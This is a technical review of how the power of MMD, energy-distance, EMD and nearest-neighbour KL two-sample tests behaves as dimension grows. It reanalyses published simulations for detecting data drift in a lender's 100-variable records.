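When a researcher compares a test's power in 10 variables with its power in 10,000, the way they choose to change the shift as variables are added can determine the result. Suppose P is a standard Gaussian and Q is the same Gaussian with its mean moved to (1, 0, ..., 0). Each further variable then adds only noise. If the mean moves to (1, 1, ..., 1) instead, each further variable adds evidence of the shift. Reddi and colleagues point out that Gretton and colleagues used (1, 1, ..., 1) in one paper and found that the power of MMD hardly fell as variables were added, but used (1, 0, ..., 0) in another and found that it fell fast. Neither paper justified its choice.

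"On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance Based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests in High ..." proposes holding KL(P||Q) constant as the dimension d grows, because KL governs how hard it is to distinguish two distributions. The paper calls this a fair alternative ("alternative" is the statistician's word for the case where P and Q differ). For example, suppose P and Q are Gaussians with identity covariance and P has mean zero. Giving Q the mean (1, 0, ..., 0) is fair because the KL is 0.5 for every d, whereas with the mean (1, 1, ..., 1) the KL is d/2, so the problem gets easier as d grows.

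### Power at a fixed KL

Reddi and colleagues simulated MMD tests on three fair alternatives: a shift of 1 in one mean of a Gaussian, the same shift in one mean of a Laplace distribution, and a change in the variance of one Gaussian variable from 1 to 4 with the means unchanged. Power fell as d grew in all three, at every bandwidth they tried. They found the same decline in a distance-based test of whether two sets of variables are independent, which is closely related to the energy distance. Removing the bias from that test's statistic made the statistic more accurate but did not increase the test's power.

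For the Gaussian mean shift, their approximation is

MMD^2 ≈ |m|^2 / [ sigma^2 (1 + 2/sigma^2)^(d/2 + 1) ].

If sigma grows more slowly than √d, the bracket with the exponent grows exponentially, so MMD^2 falls exponentially. If sigma is proportional to √d, as it is under the median heuristic, the bracket approaches a constant and MMD^2 falls like 1/d. If sigma grows faster than √d, the bracket stays near 1, but the sigma^2 in front of it grows faster than d, so MMD^2 falls faster than 1/d. For the variance change, MMD^2 at the median bandwidth falls like 1/d^2.

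The median heuristic did badly in the Laplace example because the kernel and the median used different distances. The kernel in the proof is exp(-|x-y|_1 / sigma), where |x-y|_1 is the sum of the absolute differences over the variables, but the median was computed from Euclidean distances. With 100 variables of unit scale, the Euclidean median is of order 10. MMD^2 is only about 3 × 10^-8 with sigma = 10, but about 0.001 with sigma = 100. The sum of absolute differences grows in proportion to the number of variables, so its median would have given a sigma of the right order. The example is therefore a reason not to mix the two distances, but only weak evidence against the median heuristic.

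### The best possible power against a mean shift

The noise in the MMD estimate also falls as d grows, though more slowly than MMD^2. The same five researchers worked out the net effect in a companion paper: Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*. When P and Q differ only in their means and the variables are uncorrelated with unit variance, the power of a Gaussian-kernel MMD test at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate is approximately

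Φ( n|m|^2 / √(8(d + n|m|^2)) - 1.645 √(d / (d + n|m|^2)) ).

A test based on the energy distance has the same power, and so does a specialised high-dimensional test that estimates |m|^2 from inner products between records and can detect only differences in means. MMD is therefore asymptotically as powerful as the specialised test against a mean shift, and it can also detect other shifts. When Ramdas and colleagues simulated distributions with equal means and different variances, the specialised test's power did not exceed its false-alarm rate, while MMD's power tended to 1.

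The theorem requires the two distributions to share a covariance matrix that is not dominated by a few directions. Each record must be a linear transformation of independent variables with at least eight finite moments, and |m| must not be too large. The sample size may grow with d, but more slowly than d^1.5 when the variables are independent. The bandwidth must grow faster than the median distance, which excludes the median heuristic. The researchers expect the result to hold for the median heuristic too, and their simulations support this, but they could not prove that the second-order part of the estimate is approximately Gaussian at that bandwidth.

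They also prove that, for Gaussian data with uncorrelated variables of equal variance, no test with the same false-alarm rate has higher power in its worst direction of shift than the formula gives. MMD reaches this limit, including the constants.

The two papers agree. At a fixed |m|, the first term in the formula shrinks as d grows, and power drops towards 5 per cent, as in the simulations. But every test that has to treat all directions equally loses power at this rate. If KL is fixed, the problem stays equally hard as d grows only for someone who already knows P and Q, and the lender does not know which of a hundred directions the shift is in.

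The table shows this for n = 50 records per sample when one variable's mean shifts by 1. The second column comes from the formula. The third column gives the power of testing each variable's mean separately, with the threshold corrected for d tests, and the last gives the power of testing only the variable that shifted. These two tests assume known variances.

| d | MMD | Each mean tested separately | Only the variable that moved |
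|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 54% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 67% | over 99.9% |

The third column is consistent with the optimality result, which concerns the worst direction. Separate tests do well here because the whole shift lies in a single variable, and they would do badly if the same |m| were spread thinly over all the variables. I take this as the main practical qualification to the fair-alternative simulations, which used a shift that simple per-variable tests detect better than MMD does.

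The sample size MMD needs rises roughly like √d. For 80 per cent power at |m| = 1, the formula gives about 80 records per sample with 100 variables and about 710 with 10,000. The linear-time estimate needs far more data. Ramdas and colleagues derived its power in 2014 for data whose covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity. Their theorem lets n and d grow at any relative rate and holds for any sigma of order √d or more, so it covers the median heuristic. The power is approximately Φ(√n |m|^2 / √(8d + 8|m|^2) - 1.645). With 100 variables and |m| = 1, 80 per cent power takes about 5,000 records per sample, compared with 80 for the full estimate.

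### Many more variables than records

In high dimensions, MMD loses power against differences other than a mean shift. Zhu and Shao study permutation tests that use the energy distance or MMD with sigma proportional to √d. They let d grow while n stays fixed or grows much more slowly, and they assume that the variables depend on each other only weakly. It is enough, for example, that variables far apart in some ordering are independent and that n^2 is small compared with d.

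Under these conditions, power tends to 1 as d grows if either the squared difference in means or the difference in variances, averaged over the variables, does not vanish. The differences in variances are averaged with their signs, so a rise in half the variances can cancel a fall in the other half.

Conversely, suppose that |m|^2 and the difference in total variance are both small compared with √d / n. If n grows with d, power does not exceed the false-alarm rate in the limit, however the covariances change. If n is fixed, the same holds if the sum of the squared changes in the covariances is also small compared with d. These tests can therefore be practically unable to distinguish two distributions that have identical histograms for every variable but differ in how the variables move together.

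This happens for the same reason as the weak response to variance inflation. With many weakly dependent variables, the kernel is almost linear in the squared distance, and the average squared distance does not depend on the covariances.

Zhu and Shao simulated data with 500 variables, with 70 records in one sample and 30 in the other. When they raised standard deviations by 5 per cent, the MMD and energy tests had very little power, while two tests from other papers detected the change easily. But one of those two tests had barely any power against a small mean shift, which MMD and the energy distance detected well. Song and Chen designed their generalised kernel test for changes like the increase in standard deviations.

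Replacing the Euclidean distance in the energy distance with the sum of absolute differences gives the sum of the energy distances of the single variables. Even with unlimited data, a test based on this sum cannot detect a shift that changes only the dependence between variables, whereas the Euclidean version can. In high dimensions, however, the test with absolute differences can have more power. When Zhu and Shao compared Gaussian variables with uniform or two-valued ones of the same mean and variance, only that test had appreciable power.

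### Which moments become detectable

More records relative to variables bring back the differences that the straight-line approximation hides. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, expand the kernel to higher and higher order. Each further term involves higher moments (averages of products of more variables), and each is smaller by some power of d, so it takes a larger sample to rise above the noise. With N for the total number of records in both samples:

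| N grows more slowly than | MMD mainly detects differences in | This rate at d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| d^0.5 | means and total variance | 10 |
| d^1.5 | means and all covariances | 1,000 |
| d^3.5 | the first four moments | 10,000,000 |

If the means and the total variance are equal, the covariance change adds a term of order |D|^2 / d^2 to MMD^2, where |D|^2 is the sum of the squared changes in the covariance matrix. The standard deviation of the estimate is of order 1 / (N √d), so the ratio of the term to the standard deviation is of order N |D|^2 / d^1.5. Under Yan and Zhang's assumptions |D|^2 grows no faster than d, so the ratio tends to zero if N grows more slowly than √d, which gives the first threshold.

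If 100 independent standard Gaussian variables become correlated, at 0.5 for adjacent variables, 0.25 for those two places apart, and so on, KL(Q||P) is 14.2, which is very large. The formula gives about 460 records per sample for MMD to reach 80 per cent power at the median bandwidth. A mean shift with the same KL would need fewer than ten.

Yan and Zhang assume that each record is a linear transformation of independent variables with eight finite moments, or more for the higher rows. They also assume that sigma is proportional to √d and that the variance in every direction stays bounded as d grows, which excludes equal correlations between all pairs of variables. Neither these theorems nor Zhu and Shao's cover the covariance change from the Gaussian table, because its variance along the shared direction would keep growing with d.

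Their simulations match the predictions. With 50 variables, they compared Gaussian data with Poisson data of the same mean and variance, so the third moment was the first to differ. Power stayed near the false-alarm rate until n approached d^1.5 (about 350), and then rose.

For a pure mean shift, neither the kernel nor its bandwidth sigma affects the asymptotic power. For a pure covariance change, the Gaussian kernel gains power as sigma falls, and the smallest sigma they tried, about a third of the median distance, did best. Sigma can be too small, though, and in Yang's simulations power dropped sharply at a quarter of the median distance. The energy distance has no bandwidth, and its asymptotic power equals that of a Gaussian kernel with sigma set to the median distance.

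Gao and Shao approach the problem from the other side, with n growing faster than d. They do not require a linear model, but their power results assume that variables more than some distance apart are independent, that the kernel is smooth, and that every variable has bounded moments up to the 128th. They proved that power tends to 1 in the following cases:

- The squared mean shift or the change in total variance is of order d. No restriction on the growth of n is necessary.
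- Either of these is only of order √d. It is enough that n grows faster than d.
- The means are equal and |D|^2 is of order √d, with a still smaller change in total variance. It is enough that n grows faster than d^2.

The third case seems to conflict with Zhu and Shao, who prove that the same change can be undetectable. Gao and Shao explain that one result applies when there are far more variables than records, and the other when there are far more records than variables.

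Their conditions are sufficient but may be much stricter than necessary. For a difference that first appears in the third moment, they require n to grow faster than about d^3, while Yan and Zhang's theory and the Poisson simulation put the threshold near d^1.5.

### Matching distances and nearest neighbours

These proofs all use Taylor expansions, which work because the MMD estimate averages a smooth function over all pairs of records. The matching estimate of EMD averages only the pairs in the best matching, and those pairs change with the data. The nearest-neighbour estimate of KL uses the shortest distances from each record. Neither reduces to an average over typical pairs, so the expansions do not apply. Yan and Zhang list the Wasserstein distance as future work.

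The earlier guarantees and lower bounds for EMD and sliced EMD concern the hardest shifts to detect at a given distance, so they do not give the power against a particular mean shift or covariance change. Zhao and Lai's rates for nearest-neighbour KL describe the error of the estimate, not the test's power. For EMD and nearest-neighbour KL, the arguments about interpoint distances are therefore still heuristics to check by simulation.

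### Reading the theorems at a fixed n and d

The rows of Yan and Zhang's table depend on how n grows with d, but the lender has only one pair of values, n = 5,000 and d = 100. That pair lies on the curves n = 50d, n = 500√d and n = d^2 / 2, which belong to different rows. Comparing 10,000 records with the thresholds 1,000 and 10,000,000 suggests that third and fourth moments might matter, but the theorems omit the constants multiplying these rates. The rates are more useful for judging how a change of plan would affect the number of records needed. If the lender doubles the number of variables by adding columns that do not shift, it needs about 1.4 times as many records to keep its power against a small mean shift, and about 2.8 times as many to keep it against a fixed change in a few covariances.

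One power formula for mean shifts has explicit constants, and for the lender it predicts that MMD has 80 per cent power when every mean moves by about 0.013 standard deviations. The difference between two sample means of a single variable has a standard error of 0.02, so MMD would usually detect a shift too small to show up in any single column. The theorem requires n to be small compared with d^1.5, which is 1,000 here, so 5,000 records are too many. The formula still agrees with the exact Gaussian calculation. For a shift of 0.04 in every mean, both give an MMD^2 of about 28 times the standard deviation of its estimate under P = Q.

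The approximations are less reliable with a few hundred records or strongly correlated columns. Real data have blocks of related columns, such as several measures of debt, and heavy-tailed amounts of money, but the theorems hold only when both are limited. A lender can check the power by repeatedly drawing two samples of the planned size from last year's records, adding the shift it worries about to one of them, and counting how often the permutation test detects it.

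## A direct simulation of all three in 100 dimensions

The arguments about EMD and nearest-neighbour KL are heuristic, so they need checking by simulation. Tan and colleagues at American Express tested all three distances on 100 simulated Gaussian variables, with small shifts like those in the exact calculations. They set the tests to a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and simulated each case 100 times, so the miss rates in their tables have standard errors of up to 5 percentage points.

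### The batched-distance test

Tan and colleagues wanted a test that stays fast on very large samples. Their test needs three samples of equal size: the data that trained the model, a reference sample from the same distribution, and the current sample.

1. Cut each sample into batches of, say, 100 records.
2. Compute the distance from the first training batch to the first reference batch, and from the same training batch to the first current batch. Subtract one from the other.
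3. Repeat step 2 for the second batch of each sample, the third, and so on.
4. Divide the average difference by its standard error, and raise an alarm if the result is above about 2 or below about -2. This is a paired t-test.

With no shift, both distances in step 2 have the same bias, so their difference averages zero. The t-test requires independent batches, and enough of them for the average to be roughly Gaussian.

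Ho and Shieh proposed averaging a statistic over blocks of data, and *B-tests* (Zaremba, Gretton and Blaschko, 2013) applied the idea to MMD. On a hard two-dimensional problem, the block test with √n records per block needed 886 records per sample to bring both error rates to 5 per cent, while the full MMD test needed about 190. With 2,000 records, the block test took 0.06 seconds and the full test with 1,000 shuffles took 129 seconds.

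To choose a batch size, Tan and colleagues divided 5,000 records in seven ways, from 1,000 batches of 5 to 10 batches of 500. MMD did better with large batches. EMD and KL detected a rise in variance best when the batch size was between half and twice the number of batches. They recommend a ratio of 1 to 2, such as 50 batches of 100.

### Miss rates at an equal computing budget

The main experiment compares the batched test with a permutation test and with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on each variable. The permutation test pools the training and reference samples and compares them with the current sample, using 100 shuffles. The KS test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions. It raises an alarm if any of the 100 variables has a p-value below 0.0005, a Bonferroni correction that keeps the overall false-alarm rate at about 5 per cent.

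Each method had a budget of about 10^8 computing steps, so the sample sizes differ greatly. The table gives miss rates in per cent, with false-alarm rates in the second row.

| | EMD, batched | EMD, shuffled | MMD, batched | MMD, shuffled | KL, batched | KL, shuffled | KS per variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records per sample | 5,000 | 76 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 87,900 |
| False alarms | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
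| Every mean 0.01 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 94 | 94 | 92 | 0 |
| Every mean 0.02 | 96 | 96 | 85 | 93 | 95 | 93 | 0 |
| Every mean 0.03 | 91 | 93 | 25 | 96 | 98 | 95 | 0 |
| Every mean 0.04 | 89 | 95 | 1 | 84 | 91 | 93 | 0 |
| Every variance 1.005 | 70 | 95 | 97 | 95 | 69 | 93 | 98 |
| Every variance 1.01 | 16 | 93 | 96 | 95 | 16 | 90 | 95 |
| Every variance 1.05 | 0 | 40 | 83 | 93 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Every variance 1.10 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
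| Every correlation 0.05 | 93 | 76 | 63 | 92 | 5 | 97 | 91 |
| Every correlation 0.06 | 95 | 78 | 40 | 92 | 0 | 99 | 93 |
| Every correlation 0.07 | 90 | 61 | 3 | 86 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Every correlation 0.08 | 91 | 53 | 3 | 89 | 0 | 100 | 99 |

Among the batched tests, only MMD detects the mean shifts. EMD and KL detect a 1 per cent rise in variance that MMD almost always misses. KL is by far the best at detecting correlations, and EMD misses them about as often as a test that ignores the data.

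A misprint in the paper affects the last eight rows. The paper gives the current data in the variance and covariance cases a mean of 1 in every variable, but the simulated mean must have been 0. With 87,900 current records and twice as many in the pooled sample, a shift of one standard deviation is about 240 standard errors in each variable, so the KS test could not have missed it. Yet the test missed 98 per cent of the cases with variance 1.005 and at least 91 per cent of the covariance cases. Miss rates this high fit a mean of 0, because a test that compares variables one at a time should miss about 95 per cent of shifts that leave every variable's distribution unchanged.

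### What the true distances predict

For MMD, theory predicts the results well. With no shift and the bandwidth at the median distance, the difference between two batch estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.00104, so the average over 100 batches has a standard error of about 0.0001. The true MMD^2 is 0.00048 for the mean shift of 0.04, 0.00018 for the correlation of 0.05 and 0.000094 for the variance of 1.05. The average difference is therefore 4.6, 1.7 and 0.9 standard errors from zero, and an alarm requires about 2. The calculated miss rates are 1, 63 and 86 per cent, and the simulated rates were 1, 63 and 83 per cent.

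The same calculation comes within 5 percentage points of the simulated rate in eleven of the twelve MMD cases. The exception is the correlation of 0.07, where the calculated rate is 13 per cent and the simulated rate is 3 per cent. Tan and colleagues do not state their bandwidth, but this agreement suggests it was close to the median distance. The agreement is also further evidence that the mean was 0.

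The true EMD and KL did not predict which shifts the tests detected. The true EMD is about 0.25 for the variance of 1.05 and between 1.15 and 1.20 for the correlation of 0.05, but the batched EMD test always detected the variance change and missed the correlations 93 per cent of the time. The true KL is 0.06 for the variance change and 0.08 for the mean shift, but the KL test always detected the variance change and missed the mean shift 91 per cent of the time.

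The interpoint distances explain the EMD results. A mean shift of 0.04 increases the distance between matched records by about 0.006, and a variance of 1.01 increases it by about 0.03. By a rough calculation, the average difference over 50 batches has a standard error of about 0.01, mostly because some batches contain longer records than others. This gives miss rates of about 91 per cent for the mean shift and 14 per cent for the variance change, compared with 89 and 16 in the simulation. Correlations in the current data do not change how much the inner product of a training record and a current record varies, so the matching can find pairs as close as it could without correlations.

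The distances inside the training batch are the same in both KL estimates of step 2, so they cancel. The KL test therefore only compares how far the training records are from their nearest current record and from their nearest reference record.

The heuristic for typical distances predicts that a variance of 1.01 raises the KL estimate by 0.25 and a mean shift of 0.04 raises it by 0.04. The test detected the variance change 84 per cent of the time, which implies that 0.25 is about three standard errors. The mean shift then raises the estimate by only half a standard error, so the test should miss it about 93 per cent of the time, close to the 91 per cent in the simulation. The tail approximation predicted that a correlation of 0.05 would lower the estimate by about 0.3, or between three and four standard errors. The test probably detects correlations because the estimate falls, even though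 the true KL divergence rises.

### Why the permutation tests did so badly

Tan and colleagues conclude that batching beats permutation testing when computing time is limited. But the permutation tests had between 76 and 100 current records, while the batched tests had 5,000 or 10,000. Most of the gap comes from how the computing time for shuffling is counted toward the budget.

Ramdas and colleagues prove that, for a weak mean shift, the power of an MMD test depends on the square root of its computing time. A full MMD on 1,000 records takes as long as a batched MMD on 10,000 records in batches of 100, and has about the same power. The permutation test's computing budget includes recalculating all its distances in each of 100 shuffles, which cuts the sample from 1,000 records to 100.

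As Chaibub Neto (2024) points out in *Computationally efficient permutation tests for the multivariate two-sample problem*, the distances don't need to be recomputed for each shuffle, because a shuffle only regroups them. If the budget counts the distances once and then 100 rounds of summing, 10^8 steps are enough for about 700 records per sample. The power formula for mean shifts, adjusted for a pooled sample twice the size of the current one, gives a miss rate of 79 per cent with 100 records (the simulation gave 84) and about 1 per cent with 700. The batched test also had a miss rate of 1 per cent, so it has no advantage over a well-implemented permutation test in this case.

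KL would benefit in the same way, but EMD hardly would, since its cost is mostly in the matching.

Batching is a poor choice when records are scarce but computing time is not, as in the lender's case. By the power formula, a full MMD test with 5,000 records per sample should detect a mean shift of 0.02 more than 99 per cent of the time. The batched test with 5,000 records detected it 12 per cent of the time.

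Another way to save time is to compress each sample first. *Compress Then Test* (2023) proposes a kernel test that does this and runs in near-linear time. Batching can also be combined with shuffling. *Budget-Constrained Bounds for Mini-Batch Estimation of Optimal Transport* (2022) estimates a transport distance between sets of images from 20 batches and chooses the threshold with a permutation test.

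The permutation EMD test detected correlation shifts better than the batched one, with 76 records against 5,000. At a correlation of 0.08, it missed 53 per cent of the shifts, while the batched test missed 91 per cent. The difference in baselines probably explains this. Two current records that both have high values throughout, or both low values, are closer together than two independent records. Shuffling can put such records in different samples, where they can be matched with each other, so the shuffled EMD is smaller than the actual one. The batched test never compares current records with each other, so it cannot detect this difference.

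### The same comparison with equal samples

In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues left out the permutation tests as impractical and gave every other method 5,000 current records, split into 50 batches of 100 for the batched tests. The KS test compared the 5,000 records with 10,000 pooled records. The table again shows miss rates in per cent.

| | EMD | MMD | KL | KS per variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
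| False alarms | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Every mean 0.01 | 93 | 92 | 96 | 91 |
| Every mean 0.02 | 93 | 88 | 98 | 48 |
| Every mean 0.03 | 93 | 52 | 97 | 13 |
| Every mean 0.04 | 97 | 17 | 93 | 0 |
| Every variance 1.005 | 69 | 93 | 82 | 94 |
| Every variance 1.01 | 16 | 93 | 46 | 98 |
| Every variance 1.05 | 0 | 85 | 0 | 88 |
| Every variance 1.10 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 53 |
| Every correlation 0.05 | 94 | 79 | 30 | 95 |
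| Every correlation 0.06 | 94 | 55 | 6 | 95 |
| Every correlation 0.07 | 95 | 37 | 0 | 95 |
| Every correlation 0.08 | 94 | 23 | 0 | 95 |

The KS test's perfect score on mean shifts in the first experiment came largely from its 87,900 records, but it still beats batched MMD here at every mean shift above 0.01. EMD and KL tied on variance when KL had twice as many records. With equal sample sizes EMD is clearly better, missing 16 per cent of shifts at a variance of 1.01 while KL misses 46 per cent. KL remains the best at detecting correlations.

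Because each test misses some kinds of shift, Tan and colleagues also tried combining them. They simulated 170 earlier comparisons with known outcomes, 50 without a shift and 120 with one, and trained classifiers on the results of the four tests. A small neural network that used the p-values had the highest accuracy, 71.4 per cent, compared with 57.5 per cent for KL alone. Averaging the four p-values gave 23.1 per cent, because one test that detects no shift usually keeps the average above 0.05.

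These accuracies are averages over 13 cases, 12 of which contain a shift, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score 92 per cent. The neural network also had a false-alarm rate of 9 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for KL. Logistic regression on the test statistics is a fairer comparison, with 5 per cent false alarms and an accuracy of 67.8 per cent. The classifiers were trained and tested on the same kinds and sizes of shift, but a lender rarely knows in advance what the next shift will look like.

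### Why shuffled KL missed nearly every covariance change

The permutation test with KL raised only 5 alarms in 400 runs with correlated data. A test with no power to detect the shift would have raised about 20, so the correlations must have pushed the statistic away from the alarm region.

The p-value in this test is the share of shuffles whose KL estimate is at least as large in absolute value as the actual one. An estimate that falls from a large positive value towards zero is therefore weaker evidence of a shift. To see whether this happened, we need the estimate when there is no shift.

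The pooled sample had 200 records and the current sample 100. For samples of unequal size, the formula that Çadırcı and Singull use adds ψ(100) - ψ(199), or -0.69, to the average log ratio of distances multiplied by d. In 100 dimensions, the nearest of 100 records is only slightly further away than the nearest of 199, so the average log ratio is small, but multiplying it by d gives about 1.65. With no shift, the estimate is therefore about 1, and the shuffled estimates centre on roughly the same value. Correlations lower the actual estimate by a few tenths, so it is below most of the shuffled ones and the p-value is large.

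So the estimator probably responded to the correlations, but in a direction that the test ignored. Tan and colleagues do not report the estimates, so confirming this would take a rerun that records them. Their batched KL test is two-tailed, which is consistent with its much lower miss rates. *Power properties of the two-sample test based on the nearest neighbors graph* (2025) proves that a related test has the same weakness. For some shifts, the power of its one-sided version tends to 0 as the samples grow, while the power of its two-sided version tends to 1.

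### How far the results carry over

All the reference data are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, so rotating them doesn't change their distribution. Rotation doesn't change any of the three distances either. A mean shift of 0.4 in a single variable would therefore give EMD, MMD and KL the same miss rates as a shift of 0.04 in all 100. The KS test would detect the single-variable shift much more easily, since with 5,000 records a shift of 0.4 is about 23 standard errors. Similarly, a rotation turns the correlation of 0.05 into a variance of 5.95 in one variable and 0.95 in the others, which the KS test would detect easily. The KS results therefore apply only to shifts spread evenly over the columns.

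The MMD results for mean shifts probably hold more widely. Ramdas and colleagues simulated mean shifts in Gaussian, Laplace, beta and mixture data with 40 to 200 variables, and the power curves were almost identical.

The EMD and KL results depend more on the Gaussian data. Both tests detect a 1 per cent rise in variance because independent variables give all records nearly the same length, about 10 give or take 0.7. If every pair of variables in the reference data had a correlation of 0.3, the squared length of a record would vary about three times as much. A test that relies on records getting longer would then need roughly ten times as many records to detect the same rise. Heavy-tailed columns, such as amounts of money, would have a similar effect.

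With two or three variables, the estimates of EMD and KL come much closer to the true distances, so the true values should predict the miss rates better than they do here. Tan and colleagues simulated only d = 100, so their tables do not show at what number of variables the interpoint distances start to predict the miss rates better than the true values do.

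## Broader simulation comparisons

Tan and colleagues simulated only Gaussian data with 100 variables and shifts spread evenly over all of them. Most simulations with other settings appear in papers that propose a new test, where the test's developers choose both the competing tests and the shifts. Stolte and colleagues compared 36 methods, none of them their own, on the same simulated data.

Earlier guidance often concerned estimating the size of a drift rather than testing for one. For example, Goldenberg and Webb (2019), in *Survey of Distance Measures for Quantifying Concept Drift and Shift in Numeric Data*, assessed how suitable distances are for such estimates. A distance can estimate the size of a drift badly and still make a good test, as the nearest-neighbour KL estimate does when variances rise.

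### Thirty-six methods on the same data

The 36 methods come from an earlier review of 118. Stolte and colleagues used the settings recommended in each method's literature, or tried several where they found no recommendation. The data had 2, 10 or 50 variables, and the two samples together had between 50 and 1,000 records, split equally or 20 to 80. The reference data were normal, log-normal, heavy-tailed (a t distribution with three degrees of freedom) or strongly skewed (a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom). They repeated each simulation setting 500 times.

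The number of variables changes how hard the shifts are to detect. The mean shifts have the same total length for any d, so for normal data their KL stays constant, as Reddi and colleagues recommend. The scale shifts in normal data multiply every variance by s^(1/d), with s between 0.1 and 10, and the correlation shifts give every pair of variables the same correlation, from 0.05 to 0.8. The Gaussian formula for KL(Q||P) gives these values:

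| | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift of length 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Every variance multiplied by 10^(1/d) | 1.01 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Every correlation 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.64 |

With 50 variables, the largest scale shift raises each variance by only 4.7 per cent. Adding variables therefore makes the scale shifts much weaker and the correlation shifts much stronger.

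Stolte and colleagues simulated 500 pairs of samples without a shift and set a threshold at the value that 5 per cent of the statistics exceeded. They measured detection as the proportion of 500 runs with a shift in which the statistic exceeded this threshold. This measure also works for methods that have no test, and it saves the computing time that shuffling would take. It is not quite power, because the threshold comes from simulating the true P, which a lender does not know.

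When variances rise, a permutation threshold for EMD rises with the statistic, but the simulated threshold does not. The measure should therefore overstate how well a permutation test with EMD detects increases in variance. It also counts only unusually high values as detections. If the variances fall, the records lie closer together and the EMD estimate can drop below its usual range, which counts as a miss.

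No method was best for every shift. Methods that compare average interpoint distances did best on mean shifts. DISCO, an analysis of variance that uses interpoint distances raised to a power, ranked first, and the energy distance was close behind.

For scale shifts, the energy distance ranked in the middle, as the cancellation of variance effects predicts. The Ball divergence, which compares the shares of the two samples that fall inside many balls, performed best. Song and Chen's generalised kernel test also ranked near the top, which supports their own results. Each of its components could detect only increases or only decreases in scale, but the full statistic detected both.

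For correlation shifts, the best tests linked each record to several close neighbours in the pooled data and counted the links between the two samples. If the distributions differ, there are usually fewer of these links than expected by chance. Methods that use average interpoint distances mostly ranked near the middle.

Stolte and colleagues do not name MMD among the best or worst methods for any type of shift. But the method they rank first overall, a test by Baringhaus and Franz, is an MMD with a different kernel. The test replaces the distance |x - y| in the energy distance with a function such as 1 - 1/(1 + |x-y|^2). The constant 1 cancels, leaving the formula for MMD^2 with the kernel 1/(1 + |x-y|^2). This kernel is a weighted average of Gaussian kernels over all bandwidths, so the test does not depend on one choice of sigma. That may be why the test was rarely the best method for a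 particular shift but seldom far behind.

This test alone came within 0.1 of the best detection rate in almost 70 per cent of scenarios. Adding a neighbour-graph test, a rank-based energy distance and the generalised kernel test raised the share to 90 per cent. A test close to the best can still miss a shift, since all 36 methods did badly when only the heaviness of the tails of t-distributed data changed. A lender who ran all four tests would need a stricter threshold for each.

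Stolte and colleagues also simulated real drift, a change only in how the outcome depends on the variables. None of the methods that use the outcome detected it well.

### Low scores that come from the software

The Wasserstein distance finished near the bottom of the overall ranking, mainly because the R implementation accepts only samples of equal size, and half of the scenarios had samples of unequal size. Stolte and colleagues scored each method by its gap to the best detection rate in each scenario and gave missing results a gap of 1, the largest possible. A method that could not run on unequal samples would therefore have an average gap of at least 0.5.

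EMD itself has no such restriction, so the ranking is almost no evidence about EMD as a distance. Despite the restriction, the Wasserstein distance ranked in the middle of the table for changes in the skewness and kurtosis of chi-squared data, because so many other methods failed to detect them.

Results for the Jeffreys divergence, the symmetric form of KL, were more mixed. Stolte and colleagues estimated it by fitting the density ratio, and the most accurate version used KLIEP. At least a few runs failed in almost every scenario, and in some scenarios all 500 failed. Failures were most common with few records, many variables or strong shifts. A scenario with more than 100 failures counted as missing and also received a gap of 1.

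Despite these penalties, the KLIEP version ranked in the middle overall and did quite well where it worked. Part of the problem is the scoring, which discards infinite estimates as errors even though the true KL can be infinite. But the software also offered more stable ways to fit the ratio, and these detected shifts less often in almost every scenario where both gave results. Better code would not remove the difficulty of fitting a ratio to samples that barely overlap. The comparison did not include the nearest-neighbour estimate of KL that did well in Tan and colleagues' simulation.

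### Tests measured by their inventors

Hu and Lin tested their neural Wasserstein test on data with up to 500 variables and 250 records per sample, also with 500 repetitions. They designed four shifts:

- Mean: the first variable moves by 0.64 standard deviations, the second by 0.08, and later ones by rapidly shrinking amounts.
- Variance: the first variable's variance rises from 1 to 7.4, the second's to 1.8, and so on.
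- Detached variables: the reference records form two clusters. In the current data, five variables become Gaussian with the same mean and variance, and independent of the other variables.
- Joint only: both samples have the two clusters and every variable keeps its own distribution, but 60 variables become strongly correlated within each cluster.

The table gives power in per cent for 60, 200 and 500 variables, in that order. MMD uses a Gaussian kernel with the median heuristic. The projected distance is the test Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020, with three directions.

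| | Neural | Projected | MMD | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 91, 83, 68 | 69, 38, 14 | 91, 61, 34 | 91, 61, 35 |
| Variance | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 96, 50 | 96, 14, 7 | 51, 7, 6 |
| Detached variables | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 29, 12 | 100, 14, 8 | 36, 9, 7 |
| Joint only | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 99, 14 | 94, 5, 5 | 33, 5, 5 |

The MMD figures for the mean shift closely match the 92, 63 and 37 per cent that Ramdas and colleagues' power formula predicts once it is adjusted for the correlations in these data. Hu and Lin therefore seem to have run the MMD test fairly.

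The choice of shifts favours the neural test, however. With 250 records per sample, a shift of 0.64 in one variable is about 7 standard errors. Comparing each of the 500 means separately, with a Bonferroni correction, would detect it more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The neural test detected it 68 per cent of the time, or 93 per cent in a version that caps the number of variables a projection may use. A variance of 7.4 is even easier to detect by checking that variable alone. In the first two rows, the neural test beats other multivariate tests, but a lender who already checks each column would not need it for these shifts.

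The last two rows are better evidence, because the columns taken separately show little or nothing. But comparing the two correlation matrices would reveal the shift, because the correlation between each of the five detached variables and all the others falls from 0.5 to 0.

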